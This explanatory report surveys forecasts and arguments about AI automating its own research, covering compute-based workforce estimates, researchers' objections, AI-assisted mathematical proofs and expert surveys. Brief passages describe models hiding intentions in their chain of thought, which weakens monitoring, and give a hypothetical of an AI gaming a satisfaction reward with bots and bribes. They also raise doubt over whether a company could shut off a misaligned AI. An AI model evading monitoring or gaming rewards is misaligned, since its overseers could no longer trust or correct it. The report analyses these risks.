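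Pachocki expects the ability to monitor AI to increasingly limit progress. OpenAI relies heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. If training rewards only the outcome, the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in that reasoning. But newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down, and they are getting better at manipulating what they write. He said that OpenAI could rely on this method less and less. A laboratory that took his warning seriously might hold back an AI even if it were capable of improving itself.

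### From more researchers to faster progress

Clark's forecast and OpenAI's targets concern how much AI research AI can do. In a September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues explain why automating that research might also make progress much faster. The paper has unusually broad backing. Its co-authors include Clark, Pachocki, the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft.

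People who hold this view expect AI companies to automate their own research before most other kinds of work, because it takes place mainly on computers and many of its results are easy to measure. The companies also know this work well, have detailed records of it, and would gain a large advantage over their rivals by automating it. Automation would then start a loop in which a larger research workforce builds better AI systems, and those systems enlarge the workforce further.

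The authors' estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers comes from dividing the tokens it can generate in a day by the tokens that an AI system uses on a day's research:

10¹³ tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers

The estimate could be ten times higher or lower because the number of tokens in a researcher-day is uncertain. At 50,000 tokens the workforce would be 200 million, and at 5 million tokens it would be 2 million.

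The method comes from Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, but they calculated a researcher's day differently, by estimating how many tokens' worth of reading, thinking and writing a person does. Epoch AI, which published their work, estimated about 7 million digital workers for tasks that AI could already do. Chan and colleagues instead imagine a future system that matches top experts across AI research.

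Their estimate assumes that this expert system would need no more computing power to run than today's models. It also counts all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, including the part that serves customers. If each token took ten times as much computing power, a day's work took ten times as many tokens, and OpenAI kept nine tenths of its capacity for customers, the workforce would shrink a thousandfold, to 20,000. That would still be more than the thousands of researchers that frontier companies employ, so the argument for a much larger workforce doesn't depend on the exact figure.

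The assumption about quality matters more. A token count measures how much text a model produces, and a model can write for eight hours without achieving what a good researcher would. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can solve in hours or days. Millions of identical copies of a model may not solve a problem that one copy can't. Chan and colleagues also note that even a vast number of mediocre researchers might be unable to replace one genius.

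To show why more researchers could matter, Chan and colleagues ask what would happen if AI companies had a tenth as many. Progress would probably slow dramatically. But adding researchers may not speed up progress as much as removing them would slow it. A lab with few researchers would give up some of its best projects, whereas one with millions might have them repeat each other's work or wait for chips to run their experiments.

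### Why this loop differs from chip design

Computers have helped engineers design better computers for decades without causing an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues think AI research could be different because AI would do so much of the work. Better chips make chip-design software faster, but engineers still have to do much of the rest. AI could replace people in a growing share of research tasks, so each improvement in AI would speed up a larger part of the process that produces the next one.

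Amdahl's law shows why automating AI research could accelerate it suddenly. If a tool does 20% of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole process goes 1.25 times as fast. At 90% automation it goes 10 times as fast, and at 99% it goes 100 times as fast. AI's share of the work could therefore rise steadily for years while most of the acceleration came near the end. This calculation covers only researchers' working time, and experiments and training runs would still take time on the chips.

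Once AI did all the research, the workforce could keep growing without new chips, because software improvements would let the same chips run more AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that even today's rate of efficiency gains would expand the workforce 100-fold over months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold.

There is evidence that the price of running a model at a given level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. At the slower rate, a laboratory could run 100 times as many AI researchers for the same money after just over two years, and at the faster rate after about eight months. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of the fall in prices, so software improvements alone would take longer. Having more AI researchers would speed up progress only if they also became better or the extra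 copies had enough useful work to do.

Chan and colleagues think AI could overcome diminishing returns and the other possible obstacles, though they consider the evidence on these mixed and sometimes indirect. If returns to research effort stayed at the levels they take from past data, and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

Evidence of a smaller acceleration came soon afterwards. In early November 2026, Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company defines this as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate it achieved before AI contributed much to research, with AI plausibly the cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from a METR investigation that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She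 works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. At twice the earlier rate, a year's progress takes six months, compared with five weeks in Chan and colleagues' projection.

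## The view that essential ingredients are still missing

Clark and Pachocki expect today's kind of AI model, with more computing power and steady refinement, to become capable of most AI research. Other prominent researchers doubt this because they think current systems lack something important, such as the ability to learn from a few examples or to ask a good question. They don't expect a sharp acceleration until someone finds the missing ingredient. Finding it could take years of research at the old human pace if people have to do it themselves, but if today's systems are good enough to help, the ingredient could be one of the first things the self-improvement loop produces.

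### Hassabis: a loop that may close only in some fields

Demis Hassabis co-founded Google DeepMind and won a Nobel Prize for AI that predicts protein structures. In a January 2026 discussion with Amodei at Davos, he said it "remains to be seen" whether the self-improvement loop can close without a person in it, according to a World Economic Forum transcript.

His main reason was that results are harder to verify in some fields than in others. A computer can check a program or a mathematical argument quickly, so an AI system can make thousands of attempts and learn from each, whereas a chemist may have to make a compound to test a prediction about it. Hassabis could "definitely see" self-improvement working in coding and mathematics, but said that in messier fields it might require AGI itself. He also counts working robots as part of AGI, and each round of improvement could take much longer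 if it involves physical machines.

He also doubted that AI could choose its own problems. He said that thinking of the right question or theory is much harder than solving a problem someone else has posed, and that AI might lack "one or two" ingredients for it. In another talk that week, he gave a fuller list of what might be missing, according to Kahn's *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (2026): learning from a few examples, learning continuously, better long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning.

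Hassabis leaves open the possibility that self-improvement succeeds without world models (internal models of how an environment works) or continual learning. At the end of the session with Amodei, he said that researchers would have to get both to work if self-improvement did not "deliver the goods" alone.

Four months later he closed Google's annual developer conference by saying that humanity was in "the foothills of the singularity". His explanations suggest that he had not changed his mind. He told Semafor that by "singularity" he meant "the era that we're in", in which AI agents were starting to be useful. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he described what was happening as "soft self-improvement", meaning that coding agents were making engineers much more productive, and said he had picked "a little bit provocative" terms so that governments and economists would start to prepare. In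 June, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he suggested that people would realise ten years later that they had been in the foothills.

Hassabis's forecast has changed more than his argument. In January he expected AGI in five to ten years. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* reports that by October he expected it in two to three, and notes that news outlets disagree about his earlier figures. The shorter forecast suggests he thinks the gaps will close sooner, but it doesn't show which have already closed.

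### Sutskever: models that learn worse than people

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence (SSI), thinks the main problem is how models learn. In Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he found it puzzling that models did very well on hard tests, yet a model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one, and might bring back the first when the user pointed that out.

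He suspected that the tests were partly to blame. People choose the tasks that a model practises in post-training, and Sutskever thought companies often took inspiration, perhaps inadvertently, from the tests on which they wanted a new model to do well. He compared today's models to an extreme version of a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Most people would expect a better career from a student who also does well but has practised for only 100 hours.

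Sutskever thinks the underlying weakness is that models generalise "dramatically worse than people", meaning they are worse at applying what they have learned to unfamiliar cases. He accepted that evolution gave people a head start in sight and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for millions of years. But people also reliably learn mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. He concluded that people may have a better way of learning.

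He also discussed a way to make present training more efficient. A model working on a long problem may take thousands of steps before a grader scores its answer, and it learns nothing until then. A *value function* estimates along the way whether the work is going well, much as a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. This would matter a great deal for AI research, where a project can take months to succeed or fail. But Sutskever thought a model could learn the same things without a value function, only more slowly, so value functions would not fix poor generalisation.

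He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies could count on getting better results from bigger models and more data. He did not believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, so he expected a new age of research, "just with big computers". He said there were now more companies than ideas. He also pointed out that no experiment in the original Transformer paper had used more than 64 chips, which suggests that a major idea can be shown to work on modest hardware. Pachocki, by contrast, thinks that whoever has the most computing power tends to make the important advances.

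Sutskever said he had ideas about what the missing principle might be but could not discuss them, so this part of his case is impossible to assess. He also said that human neurons might do more computation than people assume, which would make them harder to match.

Even if he is right about generalisation, a laboratory may be able to work around the problem. It needs a model that is good at AI research, not one that can learn any job as a person would, and it can build training tasks from its detailed records of that research. The model would still struggle when the research became unfamiliar, which is also when a new idea would be most valuable.

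In Sutskever's view, change could still be fast once someone finds the principle. He imagines a superintelligence as something like a brilliant and eager 15-year-old who knows little but can learn any job. Patel suggested that copies of such a system could learn different jobs and then pool what they knew, which people cannot do. Sutskever thought this could lead to very rapid economic growth, though he found its speed hard to predict.

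### LeCun: no model of the world

Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, goes further than Hassabis or Sutskever and says large language models will never reach human-level intelligence, however large they become. He left Meta in November 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, partly because he disagreed with Meta's decision to concentrate on these models.

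LeCun argued at Davos that language models had succeeded because "language is easy". They could pass the bar exam and write code, but there were still no domestic robots and no cars that could drive themselves everywhere. Kahn reported that LeCun thinks language models lack a world model that connects causes with effects and predicts what will probably happen next. People plan by predicting the consequences of their actions, and LeCun could not imagine a capable agent that couldn't do this. His company hopes to train such models on video. Some video systems predict every pixel of the next frame, but LeCun wants his models to predict at a more abstract level, closer to objects and concepts.

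If he is right, automated AI research could keep producing better language models until it reached the limit of what language models can do, without leading to anything very new.

But AI research takes place mostly on computers, where an agent can run code to see what it does instead of having to predict it. Prediction matters more for training runs that occupy thousands of chips for months. Nobody can try every possible design at that scale, so a researcher needs a good sense of what each would do. An automated researcher might therefore need a model of how neural networks behave in training rather than of the physical world, and records of past experiments could help build one.

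### Socher: self-improvement within limits

Richard Socher is the chief executive of Recursive, a start-up trying to build AI that does the work of AI researchers. He does not think a missing breakthrough rules out self-improvement. In January 2026 he told Axios, "AI is code, and AI can code" (*Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*, 2026). But he thinks the process will stay within bounds, and Lichtenberg's *Richard Socher's startup is teaching AI to build itself* (2026) reports three reasons he gave in December.

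His first reason is that even a robot factory that built robots would need supplies, and self-improving software still needs computing power. Socher describes self-improvement as a matter of degree. At Recursive, people also define the rewards and the environments in which the AI develops, and he believes this gives them enough control.

The second is commercial. He argued that if a company spends billions of dollars on an AI and it pursues the wrong goal, the company will turn it off because customers won't want it. Lichtenberg pointed out that this assumes the company will still be able to turn it off.

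Socher thinks a general pause would only protect whoever is ahead, and that other countries would not slow down until they were in the lead. This is a reason not to stop self-improvement, but it isn't evidence about how fast self-improvement could go.

The supply-chain argument works well against an explosion that depends on robots and new factories, but less well against a software-driven one, which needs no new chips. Socher's own example also weakens his point about control, because people define the AI's reward and it still does something they don't want. An AI told to raise a customer satisfaction score might create a million bots to call the company's hotline and leave perfect ratings. If told to count only real customers, it might offer them $1,000 gift certificates for a top rating.

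### Intelligence as a social achievement

The AI researcher François Chollet objected to the whole idea in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence depends on a body, on surroundings and above all on a culture, rather than being a quantity stored in a brain. In his view, much of the ability that people credit to individuals comes from their culture's language, books and tools, and civilisation's knowledge is the work of billions of people over many generations. A better brain in the same surroundings, he thought, would soon be limited by them. No single human brain has designed one more intelligent than itself, and Chollet saw no reason to expect a single machine to do so.

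This is a strong objection to Good's lone machine, but a modern laboratory looks more like the civilisation in Chollet's argument. Its AI systems would run as millions of copies, with access to published research, a shared codebase and the records of earlier experiments. This shared material would grow as the systems worked. Unlike the members of a human society, though, the copies would all come from the same training, so they may share blind spots and miss problems that an outsider would notice.

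In *Science* in March 2026, the sociologist James Evans, the philosopher Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a senior technologist at Google, also started from the premise that intelligence is social, but they argued that an intelligence explosion could be social too. They wrote that reasoning models already do better by simulating something like a debate between different points of view. The next intelligence explosion would resemble the growth of a city, with people and AI systems in many specialised roles. Such a city would need institutions that let its members check and correct one another. According to Axios, Agüera y Arcas later warned that AI was advancing faster than today's political, economic and legal institutions could absorb it.

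The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more sceptical of sudden change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the products people build with them, and both from organisations' slower adoption of those products and rearrangement of their work. Factories, for instance, gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and jobs.

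Their argument applies more to the economy than to the laboratories, which can use a new model in their own research without waiting for customers to adopt it. At Davos, Hassabis rejected the label "normal technology", but the interviewer had used it in another sense, to ask whether followers could catch up with the leader.

### The mathematical proofs and the question of originality

Most of these arguments predate AI's largest successes in mathematics, which are the best evidence so far on whether AI can have original ideas.

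On 6 October 2026 OpenAI announced 377 results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. This is a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis of 1859, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many primes there are up to any given number. If the full hypothesis is true, the error in that estimate is at most roughly the square root of the number. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion, and the estimate would be off by at most about a million. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis allows larger errors but still limits them far more tightly than any earlier proof.

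According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), an AI proved the hypothesis by finding hidden connections between old concepts, although experts had expected a proof to need new ones. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the AI used, called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

On the same day, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems no practical algorithm can do even slightly better than the standard approximations. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounted that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said this proof invented a completely new construction. Together, the two proofs cover two kinds of originality: combining known ideas in an unexpected way and creating something new.

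On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the work and Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. Alpöge started with an easier version of the problem, then moved to a setting in which he hoped to combine two ideas. They released the proof as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. The next day, two organisations that develop Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it.

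The originality of this proof is hard to judge because no readable version exists. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt to write one ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The theorem is true, but mathematicians can't yet identify the idea that makes the proof work.

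People had posed all three problems, so the proofs do not settle Hassabis's doubt about whether AI can find good questions. An earlier episode bears on it slightly. When staff asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis earlier in 2026, it failed but produced a different result about prime numbers, offered to write it up as a paper and recommended that a human expert check it. Anthropic called the result an unintended by-product that extended mathematicians' existing ideas, but Claude had at least recognised that a result nobody had asked for was worth reporting. At the time, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been the week before, but the proof came before the end of the year.

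Hassabis has proposed a harder test, the "Einstein Test", in which developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. This would test how efficiently the system learns as well as how original it is, because models need far more text than people do to become competent, and much less text survives from before 1911 than exists today. A system could fail because it never learned physics properly, which would support Sutskever's point about learning rather than Hassabis's about creativity.

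### From proofs to AI research

Mathematics is unusually well suited to AI because a proof checker can verify a proof quickly and with certainty. An AI system can test thousands of ideas with little computing power and needs only one to work. Experiments in AI research take longer and give less reliable results. They use chips, their results may be partly luck, and a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, as happened with the Claude agents' method for supervising stronger models. The more time and computing power an experiment takes, the more important it is to choose a good one at the start.

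Even so, much AI research has a clear measure of success, such as how fast a training program runs or how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. And much of the field's progress has come from the kind of originality in the quasi-Riemann proof. The Transformer, for example, relied on attention, a mechanism other researchers had already published. Its inventors saw that they could build a whole model around it. The ability to find unexpected uses for known ideas therefore matters in AI research, even in an AI system that could never have discovered relativity.

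Direct evidence from AI research is less impressive so far. Researchers such as Karpathy have tried for years to get models to train and improve other models. John Thickstun of Cornell said in September that these efforts had brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps, as quoted in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). In the same article, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute and strongly opposes autonomous self-improvement, said AI companies were now much closer to bigger leaps.

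The 2026 proofs make it hard to argue that AI cannot have original ideas. One can still doubt whether it can tell which of its ideas deserve an expensive experiment, and tests of research taste address this narrower doubt more directly than any theorem can.

### Long projects, learning on the job and world models

AI has also become much better at long, coherent work. At its May conference, Google showed Antigravity 2.0 building a computer operating system by itself for less than $1,000. Semafor reported that the job would once have taken teams of engineers months. Antigravity is a "harness", software that coordinates AI models and keeps them on course, so part of the improvement came from outside the models. There are also many published operating systems to learn from. The Riemann proof is a larger example, but Lean could reject any step that didn't fit, and most research projects have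 no such safeguard. Sutskever's example of the two alternating bugs now looks dated, though OpenAI's automated intern still often needed human help with longer tasks.

Progress on learning from experience is harder to judge. Hassabis and Sutskever both mean that a system should keep improving as it works, as a new employee does. A standard model's parameters stay fixed once training ends, but laboratories can partly work around this. An agent can keep written notes and read them before its next task, and a laboratory can train a new model every few months on records of what the last one did. That might be enough to keep a self-improvement loop running, although each lesson would reach the model's parameters only in the next round of training. A model that learned continuously would remove this delay, which is one reason why discovering how to build one could cause a sudden acceleration.

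World models have moved from research into products. Google Maps uses Genie, a world model from Google DeepMind, to improve Street View. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, has been testing models that would let a car simulate unpredictable or dangerous situations and react to them. Hassabis told Semafor that future systems might plan in pictures instead of words, and that this was "almost certainly going to be needed". These uses show that world models can help machines deal with physical surroundings. They are weak evidence for LeCun's stronger claim that language models cannot advance further without them, since AI has done its mathematics and most of its coding without planning in pictures.

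### Companies founded to find the missing parts

Investors have backed several of these diagnoses. SSI has raised $3 billion to pursue Sutskever's ideas about learning, and AMI Labs is working on LeCun's world models. People at both companies are looking for a principle they think the large laboratories have neglected.

Recursive and Discovery Loop are trying to automate the search. Recursive has raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion, and its backers include the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD. It has released Flint, an open coding model small enough to run on a laptop. Socher hopes Flint will ease people's fears by letting them see what the company is building. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with several colleagues in the summer of 2026 to start Discovery Loop, which aims to speed up and eventually automate research in machine learning and other sciences. Google is providing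 money and computing power. At the same time, Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, focusing on the future of AGI.

According to Axios, Discovery Loop plans to use its research system first on its own AI architectures. In Anthropic's scenario for a stall, progress waits for a new idea, such as a replacement for the Transformer. If Discovery Loop's system found such an idea, AI would have produced an ingredient that people expected to have to supply themselves.

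## How much weight the leaders' forecasts deserve

Altman, Amodei, Clark and Pachocki are forecasting the progress of products their own companies sell, and they often rely on results that outsiders can't see. The dates for some of their forecasts have now passed, so those forecasts can be checked. Surveys also show how much other researchers, professional forecasters and the public, who have less inside knowledge and often less to gain, agree with them.

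### Forecasts that have come due

In March 2025 Amodei said that within three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code", and in twelve months might be writing essentially all of it. He didn't say whose code he meant. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025), from an AI safety organisation, tested a generous reading, that he meant only Anthropic's code. Seven months after the prediction, it estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the code added to the company's codebase, and around 90% on a minority of teams. The prediction was further off for the industry as a whole. When The Information, a technology news site, asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude to grade it, Claude gave it an F and estimated from industry surveys that AI wrote 20% to 25% of the code that went into production.

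Amodei was right about the direction. According to Anthropic, Claude's share of the code rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80% by May 2026. A forecast that it would stay near its early level would have been much further off than his.

Redwood Research was more concerned about how he handled the failed prediction. In the autumn of 2025 he told an interviewer that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then conceded that he meant it was true on many teams, "not uniformly". Redwood Research concluded that people shouldn't put much trust in his off-the-cuff remarks, even about simple facts. It did trust precise claims in Anthropic's system cards, the technical documents published with its models, because the company has more ways of catching errors in them. Another of Anthropic's forecasts, that powerful AI would exist by early 2027, can soon be checked.

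Altman has a clearer success. In June 2025 he wrote that 2026 would probably bring systems capable of novel insights. This was vague enough that an enthusiast could have counted almost any result as confirmation, but the proofs of autumn 2026 satisfy even a strict reading. A leading expert on the Unique Games Conjecture said that OpenAI's proof introduced a completely new construction.

OpenAI says it also met its September 2026 target for an AI research intern, but the company chose the target, decided what counted as an intern and took the measurements. Because the target was for OpenAI's own product, it was also partly a plan. Meeting it is good evidence that OpenAI can deliver what it schedules, but weaker evidence that it can predict how fast research will go once AI does most of it.

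More cautious forecasters have made large errors in the other direction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

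One way to compare such misses is to calculate how surprising the outcome was to each forecaster. If someone gave probability *p* to what happened, the surprise is log₂(1/*p*) bits, which is zero for a forecaster who was certain and correct. Redwood Research read Amodei's prediction as a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months, so he gave about 35% to what happened, a surprise of 1.5 bits. The Olympiad result was a surprise of 3.5 bits to the experts and 5.4 bits to the superforecasters. This comparison favors Amodei because he was looking only months ahead, partly at his own company, while the others were looking three years ahead. It also favors him because the institute singled out the Olympiad result for being so unexpected. Still, the superforecasters' record of careful forecasting in other fields did little to keep them from underestimating AI.

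### What the leaders stand to gain

Bold forecasts help companies raise money. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), a start-up founder says the laboratories "need to raise another $20 billion every year", which depends on managing investors' expectations and showing revenue growth. Anthropic now has public shareholders as well. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the company, built around the fear that AI could end humanity, has become a $1 trillion public company and is losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it.

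The usual reply is that many of these forecasts are also warnings. An executive who says that his product may escape human control gives customers reason to hesitate and governments reason to regulate. Field (2026) reports in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* that 1,224 employees of frontier companies signed a statement that their companies "could be close to automating AI research". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that work. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed the statement, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. A company that only wanted to impress investors would have little reason to ask for help in slowing down.

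But warnings can also serve a company by advertising how powerful its product is and by leading to rules that it can then help write. Anthropic drafted an AI bill that would have overridden a good deal of state law. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the leaked draft stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the bill it was based on, and not clearly better than passing no bill.

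The leaders have reasons both to exaggerate and to hold back, so their motives are a poor guide to how reliable their forecasts are. The form of a statement is a better one. A careless remark on a podcast has almost no consequences for an executive, whereas a misleading statement in a stock-market filing can lead to lawsuits. Anthropic's disclosure to investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration therefore deserves more weight than similar remarks in interviews, although companies also use filings to disclose things that may never happen.

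The leaders' one real advantage is that they see models before anyone else. Half of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear view expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves. If companies do, that advantage will grow, and outsiders will be less able to check what insiders say. But inside knowledge doesn't guarantee accuracy. Amodei's claim that his prediction had come true was about his own company's code.

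### Researchers at the companies and at universities

Interviewees who speak anonymously have less reason to impress investors. In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at frontier companies, four used to work at one, nine were at universities, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. The interviewers asked whether AI would automate AI research and by what path, what companies would do with such systems, and what risks and rules might follow.

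Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But 16 expressed some doubt about explosive growth. According to Field, nearly everyone accepts the "self-improvement" part, but they disagree about the "recursive" part, which is whether the gains would compound into a runaway process.

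The company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through incremental improvement. The academics were more divided, and several thought automated research would take a conceptual breakthrough. One PhD student doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change a field, partly because nobody can reliably recognise such an idea in advance, which makes it hard to train a model to produce one.

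Interviewees offered three explanations for the gap. People who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join the companies. Once there, they watch models overcome supposed limits, and one researcher thought this experience was the largest difference. The companies also answer to investors, who reward promises, rather than to academic reviewers.

Academics also face pressure to be sceptical, so their scepticism is not a neutral baseline for judging the companies' enthusiasm. One professor said of academic culture that "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough", and a PhD student said that anyone who raised the possibility of an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

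The study explains the gap better than it measures it. The sample was small and not random, and ten participants came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations. Field interpreted the transcripts without a second person to check his categories. The team also used Claude to sort participants' positions for some of the comparisons.

### Anthropic's staff and the American public

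A much larger comparison comes from Anthropic. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the Anthropic staff who responded, but only 39% of US adults, expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Respondents estimated when AI would be technically able to do each of eight tasks, including this one, as well as a skilled professional, whether or not anyone used it for them. The easiest task was writing an everyday email.

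A Korean-language summary by Park, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), describes the method. In August 2026 the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an online panel and weighted the answers to match the US population. Anthropic polled 1,334 of its own employees in the same month. The adults could answer "don't know", and the researchers left out the 12% to 21% who did so on each question, so the 39% is a share of the adults who had an opinion. Staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option.

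The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but differed more over how useful it was. Among Anthropic staff, 59% said that AI cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. More than half of the staff thought that AI could take over at least 80% of their current work by 2030, but only 5% of US workers thought the same about their own jobs. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong.

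Sacher and colleagues conclude that the two groups have similar ideas about how AI affects jobs but different expectations of what AI will be able to do. Daily use of the best models could explain the difference, since much of Anthropic's work is programming, at which AI is unusually good. The company may also attract people who already expect fast progress. A single survey can't separate these explanations, and employees who own shares also have a financial stake in AI's progress.

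The researchers also entered each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model. The median result for staff was 17.1% growth in US output in 2030, within the 10% to 20% range Amodei has suggested. For the public it was 5.4%, far above recent US growth. On this evidence, Amodei's forecast is typical within his company, and the public expects large changes too. However, the growth figures depend on the model as well as the answers.

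### A panel that expects a broader milestone later

The latest dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of experts, superforecasters and the public, introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025). Many of the experts surveyed don't build AI. Of the 277 who took part in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 were researchers at policy think tanks.

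The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports answers its panellists gave in April and May. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that such a system existed, and the year they expected this if it happened at all.

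Both groups gave a median probability of 80% that agreement would come this century. Assuming it does, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and experts gave a 25% chance of agreement by 2039. Without that assumption, the experts' forecasts imply a chance of about 20% by 2039 (80% of 25%) and 40% by 2050 (80% of 50%). These figures are approximate because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly.

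This milestone is much harder to reach than the one Clark expects by the end of 2028, an AI that can train its own successor. A model could train its successor and still be worse at law than a good lawyer. It also wouldn't count as AGI here if its developer kept it for internal use, and the panel might take years to agree that a system qualified. Even so, if automated research set off an intelligence explosion in 2028 or soon after, it would probably produce AGI well before 2039. The typical expert on the panel must therefore doubt that research automation will come so soon, or that it will lead to an explosion whose benefits spread widely.

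The panel's shorter-range forecasts already look too cautious. Panellists predicted the longest software task, measured in human working time, that any AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median was 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

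Forecasters who expect AGI sooner have also revised their dates, in both directions. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), three researchers at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, moved their dates later during 2025. In 2026, two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved their dates earlier.

The interviews, both of Anthropic's surveys and the panel's forecasts all predate the mathematical results of October and November 2026. The share of US adults expecting AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had already risen to 44% when Morning Consult repeated the question in September. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an achievement of that rank. Anthropic's staff therefore already look closer to the truth on this question, although a mathematician steered the proof. The results are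 much weaker evidence about the panel's date of 2050, because a system that can prove famous theorems may still be worse than an experienced accountant at most of an accountant's job.

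## Whether AI research can outrun diminishing returns

Even if AI takes over AI research, progress will slow if the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the research workforce. Economists express this balance as a single number, the returns to research effort (r), so this is the most precisely defined technical precondition.

### Ideas get harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with results in a range of industries, products and firms. It found that effort was rising substantially while the progress each researcher produced was falling sharply. One example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer chip density. Each doubling takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

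Falling productivity doesn't rule out an explosion, though. An 18-fold increase in researchers is just over four doublings. At one doubling every two years, chip density doubled about twenty times over the same four decades or so, or about five times for each doubling of researchers. If better chips had also supplied more chip designers, the number of designers would have easily outgrown the difficulty of their work. Unlike better chips, better AI can supply more AI researchers.

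Chan and colleagues point out that such figures overstate what labour alone can do. The research spending that Bloom's team measured also paid for equipment, whereas a software-driven explosion would add only researchers.

### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues use an equation that is common in the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

- **A** is software quality, for example how much useful work AI systems can do with a given amount of computing power.
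- **dA/dt** is the speed at which A rises.
- **E** is effective research labour.
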